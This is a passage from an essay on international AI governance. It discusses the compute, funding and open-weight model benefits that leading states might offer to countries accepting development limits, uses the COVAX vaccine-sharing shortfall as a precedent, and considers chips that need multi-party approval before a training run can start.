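Countries that accept limits could ask for something in return, and several proposals offer it. Belfield's agency would help them with skills, access to models and computing power. He also says that Anne Bouverot, who organised France's 2025 AI summit, backed a €500 million international fund and a "1% AI" contribution toward computing infrastructure in developing countries. The fund would cover about four days of OpenAI's computing budget for 2026. At this year's spending levels, a 1% levy on capital spending by Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft would raise about $7 billion a year, which could pay for substantial regional computing centres.

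Nobody has made these offers enforceable. The New Delhi Declaration is voluntary. Belfield would withhold chips from a country that broke the safeguards, but he proposes no equivalent penalty for a leading state that failed to share. He also warns that the US government may not want to share the benefits of its joint project with anyone. Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest international funding for countries with weak regulators, but mainly so that they can track chips.

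Vaccines are a discouraging precedent. COVAX, the international programme for sharing COVID-19 vaccines, aimed to deliver two billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered its billionth only in January 2022, partly because richer countries had bought much of the early supply. Those countries had publicly supported the programme, but poorer countries could not make them wait their turn.

A country in a weak position should therefore ask for benefits that arrive early and are hard to take back. A data centre on its own territory is better than a promise of cloud access, if nobody abroad can disable the chips. A capable open-weight model that testing has shown is safe to release is better than a subscription that the US government can cancel. Leading states could also put money into a fund before the limits take effect and give the recipients a majority on its board.

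Hardware might eventually help to enforce the leaders' promises too. Belfield describes chips that would start a large training run only after several parties had approved it, and he suggests them as a way to discourage smuggling. If some of those parties were countries outside the leading group, they could withhold approval when the leaders broke their promises. The United States would probably reject this arrangement because it would give countries like Kenya or Brazil power over a training run in Texas.
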